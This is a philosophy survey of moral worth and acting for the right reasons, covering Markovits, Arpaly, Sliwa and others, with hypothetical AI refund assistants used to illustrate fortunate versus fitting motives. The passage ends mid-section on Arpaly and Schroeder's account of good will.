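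Sliwa also uses an example to argue that acting for the right reasons is not necessary for moral worth. Anna's older sister, an alcoholic who has lost her job and is months behind with the rent, asks her for a loan. Anna has little to spare and cannot tell whether the money would keep her sister housed or only delay treatment. A friend whose judgment she rightly trusts advises her not to lend it, and Anna refuses on that advice. The friend is correct, perhaps because refusing will be better for the sister in the long run. Sliwa holds that Anna deserves praise, even though she acts on her friend's advice and not on the fact that makes refusing right.

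Toppinen suggests that Anna may have a less definite belief, that refusing is either best for her sister, best for everyone in the long run, or right on some similar ground. What she believes is then evidence that refusing is right, rather than what makes it right. One could weaken the thesis to require that an agent act on either right-making reasons or evidence of this kind. Anna would still get credit for refusing, and her concern would still be directed at her sister. But the amended thesis gives up strict coincidence, because the reason she acts on is no longer the reason that justifies the act.

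Portmore, in *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, instead compares the agent's reason with the reason that would have moved a perfectly virtuous agent. Someone who saves a drowning child only for a reward fails both this standard and Markovits's. Anna might pass, since a virtuous person who knew as little as she did would probably ask a trusted friend too. But we need to know what moves a perfectly virtuous agent before we can apply the standard. If the answer is whatever makes acts right, the proposal is close to the thesis it was meant to replace.

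### Matching in strength

In Joshua Gert's statement of the thesis, the agent's reasons must match the justifying reasons in strength as well as in content. There are two reasons to repay the overcharged customer: the $20 belongs to her, and she could use it. Suppose, for illustration, that her claim has a strength of 8 and the benefit to her a strength of 2. Two assistants are moved by both reasons and nothing else, but not to the same degree.

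| | The money is hers | She could use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that justify repaying | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Motives of the charitable assistant | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Motives of the lukewarm assistant | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Both assistants are motivated by the same reasons that justify repaying the money, and both repay it when nothing prevents them. The charitable assistant's motivation is as strong overall as it should be, but its reasons have the wrong relative weights because it treats the repayment mainly as a kindness. The lukewarm assistant gives the reasons the right relative weights, but each motivates it only half as strongly as it should.

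The two assistants act differently under pressure. If a manager's demand to protect margins has a strength of 6, the charitable assistant still repays the customer, but the lukewarm one does not. Suppose instead that the customer is so rich that $20 makes no difference to her, and that the manager only grumbles, with a strength of 3. The charitable assistant's motive drops to 2, so it keeps the money. The lukewarm assistant's motive has a strength of 4, so it repays her. A motive that exactly matched the justifying reasons would have a strength of 8 and would lead to repayment in both situations.

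If the assistants' reasons had to match the justifying reasons only in content, both would earn full credit for the easy refund. That seems too generous to the charitable one, which gives little weight to whose money it is. If the reasons must also match in strength, neither earns full credit, because of the motives they had at the time and not because of what they would have done later. The cases of the manager and the rich customer only help show how strong those motives were.

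### Gert's two kinds of strength

In a 2012 reply to Markovits, Gert objects that motives and normative reasons cannot match exactly in strength. A motive has one kind of strength, which is how powerfully it moves someone. A normative reason has two. Its requiring strength is its power to make it wrong not to act. Its justifying strength is its power to make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. Since these two strengths can differ, a motive's single strength cannot match both.

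Suppose a passer-by could pull a stranger from a burning car at grave risk to herself. The stranger's life could justify a great deal, such as smashing someone's window or breaking an important promise, so let its justifying strength be 9. But nobody does wrong by declining to risk death for a stranger, so let its requiring strength be 3 and the weight of the risk to herself be 6. If the stranger's life moves her with a strength of 9, her motive matches the justifying strength but exceeds the requiring strength. If it moves her with a strength of 3, her motive matches the requiring strength but falls short of the justifying strength, and she doesn't attempt the rescue.

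Markovits could reply by keeping only one of the two strengths, but using requiring strength alone gives bad results. A motive of 3 would then be the perfect match, yet it is too weak to make anyone attempt the rescue. Anyone who does attempt it is moved too strongly, so her act has less moral worth than that of a person who repays a small debt with exactly the motive that the debt requires. Raising the requiring strength to 9 avoids this problem but makes the rescue a duty. It would then be impossible to do more than morality demands, whereas most people believe that some acts are supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty.

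Justifying strength does better, because the rescuer's motive of 9 now matches and she gets full credit. Yet anyone whose motives matched perfectly would attempt every such rescue, so only people with defective motives would ever use their permission to stay back. A strict requirement to match would also deny moral worth to some small good deeds. The lives that a charity saves could justify enormous sacrifices, so someone who gives it $20 out of real but modest concern has a motive far weaker than the justifying strength of her reasons.

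In a later essay, *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains*, Markovits (2012) asks what makes acts heroic and whether heroic acts are supererogatory. Markovits concedes that the earlier thesis captures only one important sense of moral goodness, and that people can be morally admirable in several other ways. We could therefore admire the rescuer as a hero over and above the moral worth of her act. But this does not fully answer Gert, because it would still be odd if the heroic act had *less* moral worth than repaying a small debt.

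A weaker thesis survives the objection. It still requires the agent's non-instrumental reasons to coincide in content with the justifying ones, but it no longer requires them to match exactly in strength. Instead, the agent deserves more credit the more strongly those reasons move her and the more the chief reason predominates. The rescuer then deserves a great deal of credit, the small donor a little, and the charitable assistant less than its total of 10 suggests. With this change, Markovits's account is very close to Arpaly's two clauses.

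### What utilitarians can count as the right reason

An act often has several right-making features, at different levels of generality. For example, a nurse's injection relieves a patient's pain and so increases welfare. According to utilitarians, it is right because no alternative would have produced more happiness overall. Suppose the nurse cares about this patient's pain but never thinks about overall happiness. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, argues that accounts like Arpaly's and Markovits's give ambiguous verdicts when an agent has the right attitude to some of these features but not to others. Clancy proposes a procedure for deciding which features are relevant, but the resulting account implies that many seemingly well-meaning people are morally vicious.

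Markovits uses the gap between ordinary motives and the utilitarian standard to argue against utilitarianism. If only overall happiness justifies an act in its own right, the nurse's motive does not match what justifies the injection, so the injection has no moral worth, which is hard to believe. The problem is worse if utilitarianism is self-effacing, meaning that, by its own standard, people should not be guided by it. Nurses who care directly about their patients may well produce more happiness than nurses who try to calculate it. By the utilitarian standard, nurses should then act from a motive that deprives their acts of moral worth.

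Sharadin defends consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Sharadin argues that the objection depends on assuming that the "right reasons" must be the right-making ones. Self-effacing consequentialists can say instead that the right reasons are the motives it would be best for people to have. Concern for a patient's pain is such a motive, so the nurse's act has moral worth. Sharadin also objects that the right-making view could, in rare circumstances, oblige someone to act unworthily.

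Chappell (2018), in *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction*, replies that Sharadin has confused two ways of assessing a motive. A motive is fortunate if having it leads to good results, and fitting if it reflects an orientation towards the good. Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you acquire and keep his vicious motives, and who offers you a pill that will give you them for good. Because you are good, you care more about saving the world than about keeping your own motives good, so you take the pill. Afterwards you want innocent people to suffer for its own sake. Your new motives are fortunate, because they prevent the world's destruction, but they are still contemptible.

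The example also answers Sharadin's objection that people might have to act unworthily. Chappell thinks we have to accept this, because in the demon's world you ought to take the pill, and your later acts will lack moral worth.

Sharadin could perhaps rule out the demon case by counting only motives that are best under normal conditions, but ordinary incentives can also make an unpraiseworthy motive useful. Suppose that vain surgeons practise harder than compassionate ones and lose fewer patients. Vanity would then be a useful motive for a surgeon, yet a surgeon who operated only to be admired would deserve no more credit than Kant's shopkeeper. Chappell is therefore right to distinguish useful motives from praiseworthy ones.

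Chappell believes that consequentialists can give the nurse credit without Sharadin's proposal, provided they identify the right-making features correctly. They might hold, for example, that the injection is right because of the good it does this patient, and that comparing it with other acts only establishes that no competing good was greater. Her concern for the patient would then match the reason the injection is right, rather than merely happening to lead her to the right act.

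### Agents whose motives someone can design

Few people ever choose a motive for its results, and nobody can acquire one by taking a pill. A developer who trains an AI model comes much closer to choosing the model's motives for their results. Opponents of autonomous weapons have used Markovits's work to argue that machines cannot act for the right reasons at all. Even if a machine could, its developers might have grounds to prefer that it act from some other motive.

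Suppose a shop tests two refund assistants on 1,000 overcharges. The claims assistant repays customers because the money is theirs, but long complaints easily distract it, and it misses 30 cases. The ledger assistant has no interest in customers and wants the figures in every order to agree. It misses only 2 cases. Customers are better off with the ledger assistant, and the shop may well be right to use it. Its motive is more fortunate, but it is not fitting, because making the figures agree is not what makes the repayment right.

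Sharadin's proposal implies that the ledger assistant's refunds could have moral worth if no better motive were available. The Coincident Reasons Thesis implies that they have none, and Chappell's example explains why this is no objection to using the assistant. You deserve credit for taking the demon's pill, but not for what you do under its influence. Similarly, a developer who chose the assistant out of concern for customers might deserve credit for that choice, even though the assistant deserved none for its refunds.

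Obedience might be another fortunate motive. If nobody can yet check whether a model cares about the right things, it may be safer to build one that follows legitimate instructions simply because they are instructions, so that people can predict and correct it. That would be a good reason to want an obedient model, but the model's having been told to refund a customer would still not be the reason why she should have her money back.

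The distinction also affects how to interpret a model's test results. If developers keep whichever version gets the best outcomes, they select for motives that are fortunate under the test conditions. Those motives may also be fitting, but the score cannot show that they are, and which motives are fortunate changes with circumstances. If the shop began altering its listed prices to always match what it had charged, the ledger assistant would find nothing to correct, but the claims assistant would still have a reason to repay if it noticed the alteration.

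## Whether the agent must also be moved by rightness itself

The claims assistant repays customers because the money is theirs, which is what makes repaying them right. Some philosophers would still deny it credit, because they think an agent can act on a right-making feature and yet do the right thing only by luck. In Sliwa's example, Jean drives her friend to a meeting to spare the friend embarrassment. One could reply that what Jean might do on some other day is irrelevant. In other examples, the luck is in the act itself.

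### A promise kept by luck

*Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* (Cunningham 2021) describes Lucy, who has promised her partner to take the children to school. The school run clashes with a minor work meeting. Lucy has faced this clash before, so she does not deliberate. She does the school run because she promised. The promise outweighs the meeting, so it makes the school run right, and Lucy values keeping promises for its own sake. She therefore satisfies the right-reasons condition.

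But Lucy is badly confused about promises. She thinks that work meetings take priority over promises to family, even when missing the meeting would be only mildly awkward. She also thinks she may ignore this rule when keeping the promise would make her happy. Today it would, because she rarely gets to spend a morning with her children. Both beliefs are wrong, but together they lead her to the right act.

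Luck affects how Lucy responds to her reason. She doesn't remember the promise or care about it by accident. But she puts it ahead of the meeting only because the school run happens to be pleasant, and her pleasure has no bearing on which of the two matters more. Her confusion therefore helps to produce her decision, whereas the dog-lover's excessive love of his dog had no influence on his rescue of a drowning stranger.

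Cunningham considers giving Lucy a small amount of credit but rejects the idea because an accidentally right act earns none. This seems too strict, because keeping the promise is exactly what Lucy owes her partner, whereas profit has nothing to do with what Kant's shopkeeper owes his customers. Arpaly gives an example that supports partial credit. A teacher cheers up a sad student by telling him, truthfully, that somebody liked his work. The teacher would have said it even if it were false, which would have been objectionably paternalistic. Arpaly thinks it would be harsh to give the teacher no credit, because people's well-being is part of what morality is about. Promises are also part of what morality is about, even if Lucy ranks them badly.

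Lucy's case is still a problem for the view that acting on the right-making feature is enough for full credit, though the critics disagree about what else is needed.

### Wanting to do right

Paulina Sliwa argues that the agent must act out of concern for doing what is right and must know that the act is right. The knowledge requirement excludes people who want to do right but badly misunderstand what that involves. Sliwa's example is a bureaucrat like Adolf Eichmann, who believes that morality demands unquestioning obedience to his superior.

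Ron, the extremist who spares Tamara because she is Jewish, also fails the knowledge requirement. He correctly believes that he ought to spare her, but he holds that belief for too bad a reason to count as knowing it. Huck fails both requirements, because he neither helps Jim out of concern for rightness nor knows that helping him is right.

Zoë Johnson King holds that an act has moral worth when the agent deliberately does the right thing. She treats this as an achievement, because the agent tries to act rightly and succeeds. She rejects Sliwa's knowledge requirement because people can deserve credit for right acts that were very likely to fail. For example, someone who throws a rope to a swimmer in rough water may not know that she is saving him until he catches it.

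On this view Huck earns no credit, since he isn't trying to do right. It is less clear whether Ron earns any. He tries to do the right thing and succeeds, but we don't usually call a success an achievement when it results from luck. An archer shows no skill if a crooked sight sends the arrow left and a gust blows it back onto the target. Singh points out in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* that Johnson King defends no particular account of deliberateness, so her condition doesn't settle whether Ron earns credit.

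Johnson King's case against Huck rests on the general principle that if someone has no idea that her act has a certain property, it is an accident that the act has it. Cunningham's counterexample is Johan, a highly skilled portrait painter who thinks that only paintings of nature can be beautiful. Johan has no idea that his portraits are beautiful, but their beauty is no accident. Johnson King could answer that Johan at least aims at the qualities that make a portrait beautiful, but Huck, as Arpaly describes him, responds in the same way to what makes helping Jim right.

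Singh also doubts that Sliwa's knowledge requirement supports the demand for concern with rightness. One could instead require an agent to act on right-making features and to know that they make the act right. So even if knowledge removes the luck, it does not follow that the agent must aim at rightness.

### Responding to a reason in the right way

Singh's own view combines the two motives. An agent who acts rightly earns moral credit if and only if she acts for sufficient moral reasons "as such". Moral reasons are sufficient when they are strong enough to make the act right, and she acts on them "as such" when they move her because she takes them to make it right. Her concern for rightness guides how she weighs her reasons, but rightness is not itself one of those reasons.

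To show why this is needed, Singh imagines a surgeon, Jack, who sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts the wound to let the venom out. In one version, Jack has an intrinsic interest in draining venom, and nobody would give him moral credit. In another, he has the same kind of interest in saving lives but sees nothing morally significant in saving them. Singh finds the second Jack less creepy but thinks he deserves no more credit, because the two cases are morally equivalent from Jack's own point of view.

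Whether this is right depends on why Jack is interested in saving lives. He might enjoy lifesaving as other people enjoy chess, in which case the stranger only gives him a chance to do it. Or he might want the stranger to live for the stranger's own sake. Howard offers a way to distinguish these motives in *The Goals of Moral Worth*. Most philosophers take a reason to be a fact, but Howard takes it to be a fact paired with a goal. Two people may go to a baseball stadium because the Chicago Cubs are playing, one hoping to see them win and the other hoping to see them lose. The same fact moves both, but their goals differ, so on Howard's view they have different reasons. Likewise, an egoist may give to charity because it helps people, but if her goal is the pleasant tingle she gets from helping, she does not share the altruist's reason.

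Howard still holds that moral worth requires only that the agent's reasons be sufficient moral reasons, but he requires the goals to match as well as the facts. Jack fails this test if he treats lifesaving as a hobby. If he wants the stranger to live, he passes, and it is hard to see why he should also need the thought that lives are morally significant. Howard's proposal is less able to explain what is wrong with Lucy, since there is nothing wrong with her goal of keeping her promise.

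Singh agrees that Huck earns no credit if he has the psychology that Arpaly and Markovits give him, but thinks their description leaves it a mystery why Jim's personhood moves Huck at all. Singh thinks a better explanation is that Huck tacitly treats Jim's personhood as a moral reason, and so makes a moral judgment without recognising it as one. In that case, Huck deserves credit. But it is hard to say what tacitly treating something as a moral reason involves. If it requires only that Jim's personhood moves Huck and carries great weight with him, Singh's condition is very close to the right-reasons account. If it requires more, the novel offers little evidence that Huck meets the condition.

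Ron clearly fails Singh's condition, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it right to spare her. Singh discusses a milder case of the same kind, in which Simon helps a friend move house because it is right, but thinks that doing right means benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies.

Cunningham does not require the agent to think about rightness. On the Know How View, an act has moral worth when a right-making reason moves the agent because she knows how to respond to reasons of that type. This know-how need not be perfect, just as someone can know how to play the piano without being exceptional at it. Lucy lacks this know-how because she treats mild professional concerns as outweighing promises.

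Cunningham thinks Huck lacks it too, because Huck regards Jim's personhood as less important than Miss Watson's property. Cunningham contrasts him with an imaginary "Reflective Huck", who concludes that Jim's personhood is a decisive reason to help him and that morality isn't always the most important thing. Reflective Huck deserves credit because he gives Jim's personhood the weight it should have. His only mistake is to deny that it is a moral reason.

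But the comparison between Lucy and the original Huck is weaker than Cunningham suggests. Lucy's confused beliefs lead her to do the school run. Huck has a poor understanding of what he is doing, but he helps Jim in spite of his mistaken belief about property, which would have led him to hand Jim over.

Cunningham also argues that know-how is more than a reliable disposition. In one example, Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes to help. John is a masochist and is enjoying himself, so at first she has no reason to go. Another housemate then shoots John with a pellet gun as a joke, so that he really does need help. Daisy generally responds well to people in pain, and the joker might do this every time, but it is still luck that she has a reason to help. Cunningham concludes that credit requires an ability that shows itself only in successful responses to reasons, so a high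 success rate would not be enough for a trained model to deserve credit.

Portmore considers what the agent values, not just her reasons for a particular act. On this view, an act has moral worth when it is the correct response to valuing the things that ultimately matter, such as people, in the right way and to the right extent. In Portmore's main example, a patient will die painlessly unless two surgeons, Slice and Patch, both operate. Slice can only cut and Patch can only stitch, and if just one of them does her part, he will die in agony. Both want him dead, and each has decided to take her husband golfing whatever the other does. Given that the other won't operate, each ought to go golfing. Portmore argues that even if each goes out of concern for doing what is obligatory, or for whatever feature makes it obligatory, they still do right by accident, because neither cares about the patient.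 One may doubt that either surgeon acts from such a concern, though, since each would have gone golfing even if it had been wrong.

Portmore says we don't yet know enough to judge Huck. On his view, if Huck would have protected Jim even knowing that Jim planned to murder several children, then Huck doesn't properly value everyone whom Jim's freedom might affect, and his act has no moral worth. This standard is very demanding. The dog-lover would presumably get no credit for risking his life, because he overvalues his dog, and few people value everything exactly as much as they should. A willingness to protect a murderous Jim would be a good reason to worry about Huck, but it would not show that he protected the actual Jim by luck.

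### Letting both motives count

Isserow (2020) argues in *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* that an act can have moral worth either because the agent does it for the features that make it right or because she does it out of a desire to do what is right, and that neither motive is better in itself.

Isserow defends the second motive by imagining "Schmuck Finn", who has the same upbringing as Huck. Arguments he read in moral philosophy have convinced Schmuck that slavery is wrong. But he still feels disdain for people of other races, and Jim's freedom does not move him. He lets Jim go only because he wants to do the right thing. Isserow thinks he deserves praise for questioning his feelings and refusing to act on them. Making him more compassionate would not make the act more praiseworthy, because it would remove the struggle we admire him for.

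Isserow does not give credit to people who merely follow rules. The conscientious agent is willing to revise her moral beliefs, must be justified in thinking her act right, and recognises that other people have claims on her. This makes the position more plausible but Schmuck a less pure example of someone moved by rightness alone. If he recognises Jim's claim to freedom and takes it seriously, he seems to have some concern for what makes the act right, even if he feels no warmth towards Jim.

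The table compares the verdicts on Huck as the right-reasons account describes him, moved by Jim's personhood but convinced that he is doing wrong. The verdicts on Ron, and Howard's verdict on Huck, come from applying the relevant condition to each case.

| View | What moral worth requires | Huck | Ron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-reasons account | Acting on the features that make the act right | Credit | No credit |
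| Sliwa | Concern for rightness, and knowledge that the act is right | No credit | No credit |
| Johnson King | Deliberately doing the right thing | No credit | Unclear |
| Singh | Acting on sufficient moral reasons as such | No credit, unless he tacitly sees a moral reason | No credit |
| Howard | Acting on the right facts with the right goals | Credit, if his goal is Jim's good | No credit |
| Cunningham | Knowing how to respond to reasons of the relevant type | No credit, but credit for Reflective Huck | No credit |
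| Portmore | Properly valuing everything that ultimately matters | Depends on whether he values everyone affected | No credit |
| Isserow | Concern for rightness, or for what makes the act right | Credit | Probably no credit, since he ignores most people's claims |

### Arpaly's case against having it both ways

Arpaly argues in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that a view like Isserow's is inconsistent. The argument has five steps:

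1. A motive that confers moral worth never leads to a blameworthy act by itself. If someone with such a motive does wrong through an honest mistake, we excuse her because she tried.
2. Concern for rightness as such leads people to do wrong when they honestly but mistakenly believe that an act is right.
3. So if this concern confers moral worth, an honest belief that one is acting rightly excuses wrongdoing.
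4. If believing that an act is right excuses someone from blame, believing that it is wrong deprives her of credit.
5. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong, so he gets no credit.

But if concern for what is in fact right confers moral worth, Huck does get credit. So the two kinds of concern cannot both confer it.

Some philosophers think moral mistakes always come from self-deception, wishful thinking or earlier negligence, and so are never honest. Arpaly answers that Kant probably thought masturbation was gravely wrong because everyone around him thought so and he never heard anyone question it. People also make honest mistakes in mathematics, even though its truths can be worked out by reasoning alone.

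The fourth step is the weakest. It relies on the comparison with factual ignorance. The woman who gives someone vitamins believing they are poison earns no credit, because she doesn't know that the pills will do him good and so cannot be giving them for that reason. Huck knows that Jim is a person who will lose his freedom, and protects him for that reason. His moral mistake, unlike her factual one, does not prevent him from acting for the reason that makes his act right. Isserow could therefore say that trying to do right excuses the honest wrongdoer, while regard for Jim earns Huck his credit.

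This reply would excuse the sincere Nazi. Someone who finds that unacceptable can instead reject the first step and say that a sincere wish to do right doesn't make up for such a complete lack of concern for the victims.

Isserow points out that other good motives can also lead people to act wrongly. A father may feel so sorry for his frightened daughter that he lets her skip an inoculation, but we do not conclude that love never confers moral worth. Arpaly would reply that one good concern earns only partial credit, and that the full set, in the right proportions, never leads to a blameworthy act. But it can if a concern for "morality" is added to the set. Suppose benevolence makes up 40% of a woman's motivation, respect for autonomy 20%, fairness 20%, and whatever she thinks morality requires the remaining 20%. If she thinks it requires racial purity, that last 20% can be enough to make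 her do wrong.

Arpaly's argument works best against the view that a sincere wish to do right is enough. It has less force if knowledge must guide the wish, as Sliwa requires, because an agent who knows that her act is right cannot be doing wrong. One could therefore give credit both to an agent who acts from this wish and knowledge and to Huck. But Isserow requires only justified belief, which can be false, so Arpaly's argument still has force against that version.

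Arpaly also asks whether a good person who came to accept a false moral view would act on it, like Diana, or refuse, like Deirdre. Most of us would probably prefer Deirdre, but this shows at most that her concern is better when moral beliefs are false. Diana could still have earned moral credit while her beliefs were true.

### Rescuers who did not stop to think

Arridge (2025) takes an intermediate position in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, arguing that acting because something is right can have a distinctive moral worth but never full moral worth. On this view, full moral worth requires a spontaneous response to the reasons that make the act right.

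Arridge begins with Margot, who rescued Jews during the Second World War and was arrested six times by the Gestapo. The political scientist Kristen Renwick Monroe asked her repeatedly how she had decided to do it. "I don't make a choice," Margot said. "It comes, and it's there." Many other rescuers described their actions similarly.

Arridge explains this by comparing moral skill to driving. Learners think about every manoeuvre, while excellent drivers respond to the road without deliberating. People deliberate only when they feel unsure what to do, which means that either the situation exceeds their skill or they lack the confidence of a full expert. Arridge concludes that acting after deliberation is never fully expert, and that the most creditable acts are those done as an expert would do them. An imaginary "Shmargot", who agonised over each rescue and then carried it out, would deserve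 great credit, but less than Margot.

This argument concerns how people act more than what they care about. Arpaly warns against assuming that *de re* concern is always warm and *de dicto* concern is always cold resolve. A long-standing wish to do right could presumably also produce a quick response. Margot's testimony is good evidence that someone can act heroically without consciously thinking about rightness, which is a problem for views that require such a thought, but it does not show that concern for rightness had no influence on her.

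### Two refund assistants

Suppose one of the shop's assistants returns the $20 because the money is the customer's. It cares about her claim for its own sake, but it doesn't understand rightness, so it doesn't class the repayment as right or her claim as a moral reason. It deserves credit on the right-reasons account, and also under Isserow's and Howard's conditions. Sliwa and Johnson King would give it none, because it is not trying to do right. Singh would also give it none, unless it tacitly treated the claim as a moral reason.

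Cunningham's verdict would depend on how well the assistant handles claims in general. The assistant would need to recognize, for example, that a customer's claim to her money doesn't lapse because she hasn't noticed the error, and that a loud complaint doesn't create a claim. Portmore would also ask whether the assistant values all the people its act affects. It does not if it would take the $20 from another customer's account to repay this one.

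Another assistant wants to be ethical, perhaps because its developer trained it on a document about the company's values, but it has learned that being ethical means pleasing whoever is writing to it. It returns the $20 because this will please the customer, which it takes to be the right thing to do. Like Ron, it does the right thing for a mistaken reason. It gets no credit on the right-reasons account, or from Sliwa, Singh or Cunningham. Johnson King's condition is the most favourable to the assistant, because it tries to do right and succeeds, though its success may be too lucky to count as an achievement. Isserow might give it credit if its training had given it good grounds for its belief and it was willing to question that belief, but not if it simply applied a rule about pleasing people.

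An assistant could satisfy Sliwa's condition despite some mistaken moral beliefs. If it were wrong about the treatment of animals but knew that a shop must return money it has no claim to, it could still satisfy the condition when it repaid the customer. Correcting the assistant's mistake about pleasing people could also enable it to satisfy the condition, without changing what it wants. The assistant that cares only about the customer's claim would instead need a desire to do what is right.

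## Arpaly and Schroeder: good will as a kind of desire

Most of these views explain moral credit by what an agent wants or cares about, such as the customer's claim, Jim's freedom or rightness itself. Arpaly treated moral concern as a form of desire in 2002 but did not say what a desire is. Arpaly and Schroeder (2014) offer a theory of desire in *In Praise of Desire*. They argue that people act for moral reasons, and earn praise, when they act on intrinsic desires for the right or the good, correctly conceived.

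Arpaly and Schroeder take no position on which acts are right and do not claim that moral facts depend on what anyone wants. Holton, who reviewed *In Praise of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says their main opponents are philosophers who give reasoning or deliberation the central role in moral motivation.

### Wanting something for its own sake

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Schroeder's *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep if the child were in trouble. A desire can therefore be both intrinsic and instrumental.

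Another, less familiar kind is the realizer desire, a desire for something that would itself be an instance of what you intrinsically want. Suppose a drunk is shouting in the street at night and you want to stop yourself from yelling at him. If you only want to avoid a rock through your window, your desire is instrumental. But if you want to be civil for its own sake, your desire to keep quiet is a realizer desire, because keeping quiet is itself civil behaviour rather than a means to it.

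Many moral motives are like this. Huck wants to keep Jim from the slave hunters. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that he intrinsically wants people to treat everyone with respect, and on the river that day this means protecting Jim.

### Acting for a reason

A belief and a desire rationalize an act when they make it sensible from the agent's point of view. If Nora wants tea and believes that putting the kettle on will get her some, it makes sense for her to put the kettle on.

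Such a belief and desire can cause someone's act without her acting for a reason. In a well-known example from Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire make sense of letting go and also cause it, but he does not let go for a reason.

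Arpaly and Schroeder therefore add a condition, which Hurka (2014) summarises in *Many Faces of Virtue* as the requirement that the belief and desire cause the behaviour in virtue of the fact that they rationalize it. If the climber believed instead that only cutting the rope would free him, the idea might frighten him just as much and make him lose his grip, whereas a climber acting for a reason would reach for his knife.

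This condition identifies which desire matters when a person has several. Arpaly and Schroeder allow that Huck may also have an intrinsic desire to uphold Miss Watson's ownership of Jim. That desire would make sense of handing Jim over, but it does not help cause the lie that protects him, so it does not reduce the praise Huck deserves for the lie.

### Why deliberation depends on desire

Arpaly and Schroeder argue that people can act for reasons without deliberating, although many philosophers think that we act for reasons by stepping back and weighing them. They argue that deliberation is itself something we do for reasons, as when we call considerations to mind, imagine outcomes or go back over an argument. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, we would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end.

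On their view, desire also explains why deliberation starts. A woman who is unsure whether her mother should move into a care home thinks it over because she wants to do well by her mother. Thinking helps her decide what to do, but she would not have started without some desire. Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, quotes their conclusion that reason plays a "limited, contingent, and modest role in human life".

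Holton finds the regress argument inconclusive because opponents have several defences. They could, for instance, require only that the agent recognise a consideration as a reason. Recognising is not usually an action, so this requirement does not start the same regress. To reject the requirement, Arpaly and Schroeder need cases in which someone acts for a reason without recognising it as one. Huck is meant to be such a case, so the regress argument will not be enough to convince anyone who doubts that he acts for a moral reason.

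### Urges and pleasure as signs of desire

Desire seems to be more than an urge to act, and it would be odd to base moral credit on a mere urge. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. As Pober (2024) describes him in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for wanting the radios on. He is disposed to turn them on but does not seem to *want* them on. Likewise, a tennis player who believes a certain serve will make him double-fault may become so nervous that he serves that way, though he certainly does not want to.

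People can also want things that no action could bring about. Someone may wish she had never been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Philosophers who define desire as a disposition to act can call these attitudes mere wishes, but they must then explain how a wish differs from a desire.

Other philosophers define desire by pleasure. Carolyn Morillo held that desires are episodes of pleasure, and that these episodes are releases of dopamine, a chemical messenger, by the brain's reward system. Schroeder replies that pleasure is only one of that system's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites evidence that rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the system.

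Urges and feelings also vary when the desire does not. A man who cares about a girl called Cecilia may be readier to help her when he is awake and cheerful than when he is sleepy and low. The thought of a dog biting her may upset him more than the thought of her catching chickenpox, even if he believes both would harm her equally. It would be strange to conclude that his desire for her to be well weakens at bedtime, or that he cares less about her health than about her safety from dogs. A better explanation is that urges and feelings are typical signs of desire, as fever is of flu, and that something else produces them.

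### Desire as what counts as a reward

Arpaly and Schroeder treat desire as a natural kind, meaning a grouping that science can discover behind familiar signs, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. They argue that a single thing, the reward system, causes the urges, the pleasure and the shifts of attention that people associate with wanting. As evidence, they cite the loss of motivation to act in people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the dopamine system.

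For Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire P intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward". This means that the brain represents P so that P's coming about can drive a particular kind of learning. A reward in this sense need not be pleasant or earned. In one of their examples, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to step that way again. The smile, or the approval it signifies, is a reward for him.

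Learning theorists call this signal the prediction error. Leaving out the discount for delay that full versions include, they calculate it as

δ = r + V₂ − V₁

where δ is the prediction error, r is the reward arriving now, V₁ is the reward that the system was expecting a moment ago, and V₂ is the reward that it now expects still to come. The system then revises the earlier expectation by adding a fraction of the error to it.

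In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992), which Pober discusses, monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. Suppose that juice has a reward value of 10, that nothing further follows it (so V₂ is 0), and that the system corrects half of each error. The expectation that the light produces would change as follows:

| Trial | Expected when the light is on (V₁) | Received (r) | Error (δ) | New expectation |
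|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 (no juice) | 8.75 | 0 | −8.75 | 4.375 |

If the juice kept coming, the expectation would approach 10, and the error would move from the juice to the light. The monkey cannot predict when the light will blink, so at that moment the error is 0 + 10 − 0 = +10. When the juice arrives, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The experiment found the same shift. Early on, the monkeys' dopamine systems showed a burst of activity when they received the juice. Once they had learned the task, the burst came at the light instead.

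On the reward theory, a monkey's desire for juice is the feature of its brain that makes r equal to 10 when it gets juice. For a monkey with no such desire, r would be 0 and it would learn nothing from getting juice. The desire is distinct from the error signal, since a trained monkey still wants juice that no longer surprises it. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb and the signal to the light it gives off when someone flips the switch. The bulb is there even when it is unlit, just as a sleeping person can still want her friend to be well.

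The theory can treat r as the strength of the desire. This gives a definite meaning to Arpaly's earlier idea that some people have deeper moral concern than others.

On this view, a creature unable to move or feel anything could still want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry admits that this can be hard to accept. Koi quotes a similar concession from the book, that treating something as a reward without being aware of it "does not sound very much like" wanting it for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that people sometimes discover surprising facts about familiar things.

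### Good will, ill will and indifference

With this theory of desire, Arpaly and Schroeder can say what good will is:

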